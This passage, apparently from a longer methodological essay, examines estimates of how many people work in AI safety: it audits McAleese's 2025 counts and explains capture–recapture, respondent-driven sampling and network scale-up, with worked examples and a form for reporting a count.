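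Yet his total for active organizations fell by only 16, from 620 to 604. The other four came from an addition error in the first version, whose rows add up to 649 although the printed total was 645. The corrected rows add up to 629, which matches the new summary. The number of organizations still seems to be off by one, since the corrected table lists 69, 66 of them active, while the summary gives 70 and 67. On the non-technical side, the new summary gives 500 FTEs, but the table in the post still has the old rows, which add up to 489, so a reader has to look for the difference in McAleese's spreadsheet.

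Five active organizations have rows in both tables: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety. If everyone in the smaller row of each pair were also in the larger row, the combined total would be 55 too high. McAleese probably split the staff between the tables on purpose, so the real overlap is probably much smaller.

Checking the staff numbers takes longer, so an auditor should start by writing to the ten largest organizations in the corrected technical table, which account for 287 of its 604 FTEs.

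None of these checks finds an organization that is missing from the dataset. One reader tried to estimate how many people were missing from McAleese's count by comparing its editions. McAleese's 2022 graph showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 graph showed more than 100 for the same year. If each edition adds people who had already been working for years, the latest edition must lack such people too. The reader inferred an undercount of 50% to 100%, which would mean about 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 604.

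McAleese answered that he had listed more organizations, which supports the reader's argument. But he had also stopped assuming that organizations start small, which raises the early figures without adding anyone new. A fairer test would count how many organizations that already existed in 2022 were missing from the 2022 list.

McAleese also checked his old growth model, which predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He calls 604 the "true value" and puts the error at about 20%. But 604 is another estimate from the same kind of list, so both estimates could omit the same people even if they matched exactly.

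### Changing one decision at a time

McAleese's decisions affect the total much more than his mistakes do. The table starts from the 1,109 FTEs in his first version and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 1,109 |
| Use McAleese's corrected totals | 1,104 |
| Keep only research and forecasting organizations on the non-technical side | 801 |
| Leave out MATS, Constellation and LISA | 1,061 |
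| Use the official minimum of 100 technical staff for the AI Security Institute | 1,159 |
| Add nine Chinese research groups at an assumed 10 FTEs each | 1,199 |
| Replace the 105 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Glass.ai's 373 | 1,377 |
| Add 200 to 800 FTEs for the 804 conference papers of 2026 without a known link to a safety organization | 1,309 to 1,909 |

The figure of 801 is the sum of the 620 technical FTEs and the 181 FTEs at organizations that McAleese labelled "research" or "forecasting". It is the only large reduction in the table. The addition for conference papers could be the largest increase, but it counts some people twice, because McAleese already lists university groups with about 130 FTEs. It also depends on a guess about how much work goes into a paper.

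The total of 1,377 is not usable because it combines 1,004 FTEs with 373 people. It also uses Glass.ai's broader definition of safety work for the companies and McAleese's narrower one for everyone else, so a security engineer would count at Anthropic but not at a university.

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on Olson's column, puts OpenAI's team at about 200 people and xAI's at two or three. McAleese gave OpenAI only 25 FTEs, so if Mentat's figures come from Glass.ai, OpenAI alone explains about two-thirds of the gap between the two counts, 105 and 373.

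To use Glass.ai's figure properly, the counter would have to find out how many of the 373 people are researchers and how much of their time they spend on safety. If 60% were researchers and they averaged 0.8 FTE on safety, they would add about 179 FTEs, bringing the total to 1,183.

### Estimating the missing from two lists

*Capture–recapture* estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two incomplete samples. A biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 80 fish and finds that 20 have marks. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish, so the lake holds about 400.

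For two lists of people, the formula is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of people on the lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated population. If one list has 300 safety researchers, another has 200, and 60 people are on both, the estimate is 1,000. The lists contain 440 different people, so about 560 would be missing from both.

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, which describes a free web tool for such calculations, traces the idea back to at least 1787. It lists four assumptions: the population doesn't change between the two samples, nobody loses or misidentifies the marks, being in one sample doesn't affect anyone's chance of being in the other, and everyone has the same chance of being in a given sample.

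The first assumption rules out comparing a 2022 list with a 2025 one in such a fast-growing field. A person's name serves as the mark, so errors in matching names affect the estimate. If the counter misses 10 of the 60 shared people because their names are spelled differently on the two lists, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200. Counting two people with the same name as one person lowers it. The method also requires lists of names, so it does not work on McAleese's tables, which give only a number for each organization.

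Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, used the method on scholarly documents instead of people. They chose 150 well-cited papers and collected the documents citing them from Google Scholar and from Microsoft Academic Search. About 41.8% of the Google Scholar documents were also in Microsoft's results. They divided the size of Microsoft's index, about 47.8 million English documents, by 0.418 to estimate that the web held 114 million.

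Khabsa and Giles call their figure a lower bound, because a document in one search engine is more likely than average to be in the other. They also counted only English documents, so even a correct total would leave out a paper published only in Chinese.

The overlap can also show when to stop searching. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (Loe and Jensen, 2015) proposes using it to judge how complete a literature search is, as clinical researchers have done with medical databases. If a new search for safety papers returns 100 results and 95 are already in the collection, the collection is probably close to complete for papers that such searches can find.

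### When some people are harder to find

Capture–recapture misses many AI safety researchers because some are more likely than others to be on a list. Suppose 500 visible researchers each have a 60% chance of being on each of two lists, while 1,000 less visible ones each have a 10% chance.

| Group | People | On each list | On both | On at least one | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 500 | 300 | 180 | 420 | 80 |
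| Less visible | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 190 | 810 |
| Everyone | 1,500 | 400 | 190 | 610 | 890 |

The formula gives 400 × 400 / 190, or about 842 researchers, when there are actually 1,500. Almost half of the people on each list are also on the other, because most people on either list are visible. The counter therefore concludes that each list contains almost half of all researchers, when it contains just over a quarter.

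*Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* explains that such differences between people create a positive dependence between lists, even when nobody copies one list from the other. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* points out that positive dependence makes the estimate too low and negative dependence makes it too high.

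Estimating the number of AI safety researchers from the overlap between two lists could produce a number that is too low or too high. According to Rice, who develops AI Watch, being listed on that site mostly indicates an association with the AI safety community. The same people are likely to answer a community survey, so an estimate based on these two sources would probably be too low. Combining a list of company staff who don't publish with a list of academics who do could make the estimate too high, because few people would be on both. If a list of 300 company employees and a list of 300 conference authors share only three people, multiplying the list sizes and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 30,000.

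In the invented example, a counter who knew which people were visible could estimate the two groups separately. The estimates would be 300 × 300 / 180 = 500 for the visible group and 100 × 100 / 10 = 1,000 for the less visible group, both exactly right. In practice, the counter might group people by type of employer, country and language. But people within each group will still differ in their chances of being listed, and *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that assuming equal chances can bias the result in arbitrary ways.

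Separating the groups doesn't help count people who can't appear on either list. If another 500 researchers do classified work that keeps them off both lists, the true total is 2,000, but the simple estimate is still 842 and the separate estimates still add up to 1,500.

A third list lets statisticians allow for dependence between pairs of lists, but the estimate may depend on which pairs they treat as dependent. Jones, Welton and colleagues (2015), in *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited*, estimated how many people in Bristol injected drugs. They used records from drug treatment, a needle exchange and a team working with police and prisons, which together included 2,450 people. Five of their eleven models fitted these records equally well, but the estimates ranged from 2,740 to 6,890, and the 95% interval for the highest reached 17,680.

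Jones and colleagues found two causes. The police and prison team referred people directly to treatment, which increased the overlap between those lists. People in long-term treatment also seemed to be more or less likely to use the other services than people who had just started. Without these two groups, the models agreed much better, though the simplest one estimated 2,350 people, fewer than the 2,450 already on the lists. Jones and colleagues then accounted for unstable housing, added data on drug-related deaths, and ruled out totals below the number of people already found. Their final estimate was 2,770, with a 95% interval from 2,570 to 3,110.

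Someone counting safety researchers can take similar precautions. A fellowship that places its graduates at safety organizations creates the same kind of link as the Bristol referrals, so the counter can recalculate the estimate without those graduates and see how much it changes. Official figures can serve as a check, as the data on deaths did. For example, an estimate of 60 technical staff at the AI Security Institute would indicate a problem, because the institute reports over 100.

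A good fit to the lists doesn't show that an estimate is right, because the lists contain no information about people who are on none of them. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that every such estimate needs an assumption about how the people on the lists relate to the people on none, and that no data from the lists can test this assumption. In the invented example, the two lists contain 610 people in total. The population is about 842 if the chance of being on neither list is 28%, and about 1,500 if it is 59%.

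With two lists, the counter can make this assumption visible with one number, the *odds ratio*. It is the odds of being on list B for people on list A, divided by the same odds for people not on list A. The estimated number of missing people is then:

missing = odds ratio × (people only on A × people only on B) / people on both

The simple formula assumes an odds ratio of 1. In the example, 210 people are only on list A, 210 are only on list B and 190 are on both, so the formula estimates that 232 people are on neither list and that the total is 842. An odds ratio of 2 gives a total of 1,074, and one of 4 gives 1,538. Reporting all three totals is more honest than reporting only the first. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise publishing no estimate if the person counting can't defend any range of odds ratios.

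### Asking people whom they know

Crawford, Wu and Heimer (2015), in *Hidden population size estimation from respondent-driven sampling*, note that capture–recapture needs independent random samples, which researchers can rarely get from a hidden population. Two other methods use people's acquaintances instead.

In *respondent-driven sampling*, researchers give coupons to a few members of the population, who pass them on to other members they know. Those people join the study and get their own coupons to recruit others. Researchers normally use the method to estimate proportions, such as the share of drug users who have HIV. *Estimating Hidden Population Size using Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (Handcock, Gile and Mar, 2012) presents a way to estimate the size of the population from the order in which people join.

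People with many contacts tend to join the study early. In a small population, the study soon runs out of them, and later recruits report noticeably fewer contacts. If the 200th recruit knows about as many safety researchers as the 20th did, many people have probably not yet joined. Handcock and colleagues combine this pattern with an initial judgement about the population's likely size. Crawford and colleagues also use the timing of recruitment and the record of who recruited whom.

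These estimates depend on recruits reporting their contacts accurately and on a model of how recruitment spreads. *Estimating hidden population size from a single respondent-driven sampling survey* (Yauck, Moodie and colleagues, 2024) calculates a range of possible sizes for cases where its model's assumptions fail. *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (Gile, 2010) acknowledges that the choice of the first participants can also bias its estimates of population averages, as it can with earlier methods. A study that began with five people in Berkeley might never reach a professor in Shanghai who knows none of their contacts.

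*Network scale-up* estimates the size of a hidden group by asking a random sample of a larger population, including people outside the group, how many of its members they know. Suppose machine-learning workers in a random sample know a total of 50,000 others in the profession, and 1,000 of these work on AI safety. That is 2%, so if the profession has 200,000 people, about 4,000 of them work on safety.

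*Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (Feehan and Salganik, 2014) identifies three assumptions behind this calculation: people form ties at random, they know which of their acquaintances belong to the hidden group, and they answer accurately. The first two would hold less well for safety researchers, because many work near one another in a few cities and some don't tell acquaintances what they do.

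Feehan and Salganik therefore propose a second survey, of the hidden group. Each time someone reports knowing a safety researcher, that researcher receives a report, so the total made equals the total received. The number of safety researchers is the total number of reports the profession would make divided by the average number each safety researcher would receive. If the profession would make 24,000 reports and the average safety researcher would receive 8, there are 3,000 safety researchers.

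To correct for secrecy, the counter might ask a second sample, made up of safety researchers, how many conference reviewers they know and how many of those reviewers know what they work on. Researchers who hide their work lower the average number of reviewers who know, which raises the estimate, so the sample has to include them. False reports can make the estimate too high, for example when a respondent wrongly describes a fairness researcher as a safety researcher.

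Scale-up can count company staff who aren't on any list and would ignore a stranger's questionnaire, as long as some of their acquaintances know what they do. But it is expensive and gives a number without names, so it wouldn't help a funder find supervisors.

### How a starting list shapes the result

The people or papers a study starts with can also shape its results when it doesn't use coupons to recruit. Doctoral students in social science mapped co-authorship in AI safety using 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They started from landmark papers and added others by following LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and X, and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then compared the collection with four expert reading lists, including one from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and one from a Harvard course.

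More than 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network. Universities were the most central to it, and the large AI companies wrote many papers but were more insular.

One reader objected that the collection reflected one circle's view of its canon, and that the students should say so. He noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, is cited by about 5,000 others. Another reader named research programmes such as MATS, which alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and suspected that adding all their work would give 400 to 500 papers. He also thought that universities might look central partly because these programmes borrow mentors from them. The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects opinions, and that they wanted to represent the canon as practitioners see it. They planned to compare their collection with a larger one.

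The 200 papers may suit that purpose, but they are a poor basis for conclusions about the whole field. People who read and recommend one another's work are more likely to write together, so a collection built from their recommendations will tend to look connected. It would probably omit a vision laboratory in Hefei whose robustness papers nobody mentions on LessWrong, along with the separate cluster its authors might form. The three-conference study funded by BlueDot found 2,328 safety papers without using anyone's reading list.

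The same problem would affect capture–recapture. If two reading lists share most of their papers, the formula will give a low estimate of how many are missing, but the lists may overlap because their compilers read each other's. Someone counting researchers can test how much the starting point matters by building one list from LessWrong and another from Concordia's database, expanding both by the same rule, and comparing the names. If the lists still differ greatly, neither covers the whole field.

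### Which source reaches whom

No single source reaches everyone. Nobody has measured how well each source covers each group, so the table gives rough judgements based on how each source finds people.

| Group | Organization lists | Publication databases | Online profiles | Community surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of safety organizations | Good | Partial | Good | Good |
| Academics outside safety organizations | Poor | Good | Partial | Poor |
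| Company staff who do not publish | Employer listed, numbers guessed | None | Partial | Poor |
| Government employees | Employer listed, numbers often guessed | Poor | Partial | Poor |
| Researchers in China who publish in English | Poor | Good | Partial | Poor |
| Researchers who publish only in other languages | Poor | Local databases only | Poor | Poor |
| Independent researchers and fellows | Poor, unless added by hand | Partial | Partial | Good |

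Online profiles complement a publication database well because they can show company and government staff who don't publish. Adding a community survey to an organization list mainly helps find independent researchers.

### A reporting form

Anyone who publishes a count can list the main decisions behind it on one page. The form below shows what to enter and how the entries might look for McAleese's corrected count of 2025.

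| Field | What to enter | McAleese, corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The rule for topics, with borderline cases | Organizations that focus on or contribute significantly to the safety of artificial general intelligence, including governance and advocacy; no list of borderline topics |
| Roles | Which jobs count as research, and where other staff go | Labels for organizations but not for individual jobs |
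| Time rule | Heads or FTEs, any minimum share of time, and the rule for students and fellows | FTEs; no stated minimum |
| Date | The day or period that the count describes | September 2025 |
| Frames | Every source of names or numbers | Web searches, Gemini Deep Research, data from MATS, team pages, LinkedIn and published work |
| Languages | The languages of the searches | Not stated |
| Known omissions | Groups that the sources miss, with a size if anyone has estimated it | Safety researchers at unlisted organizations; company staff who work on safety part-time |
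| Narrow total | The total under the strictest rule, with a range | 604 technical FTEs; no range |
| Broad total | The total under the widest rule, with a range | 1,104 FTEs; no range |

A report should put any estimate of people missing from every list on a separate line, with the method and its main assumption, so that readers don't mistake it for a count of people found. The count and the estimate can also include different roles. In 2023, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worked directly on existential risk from AI, and separately that about 800 worked in complementary roles, a figure it called highly uncertain.
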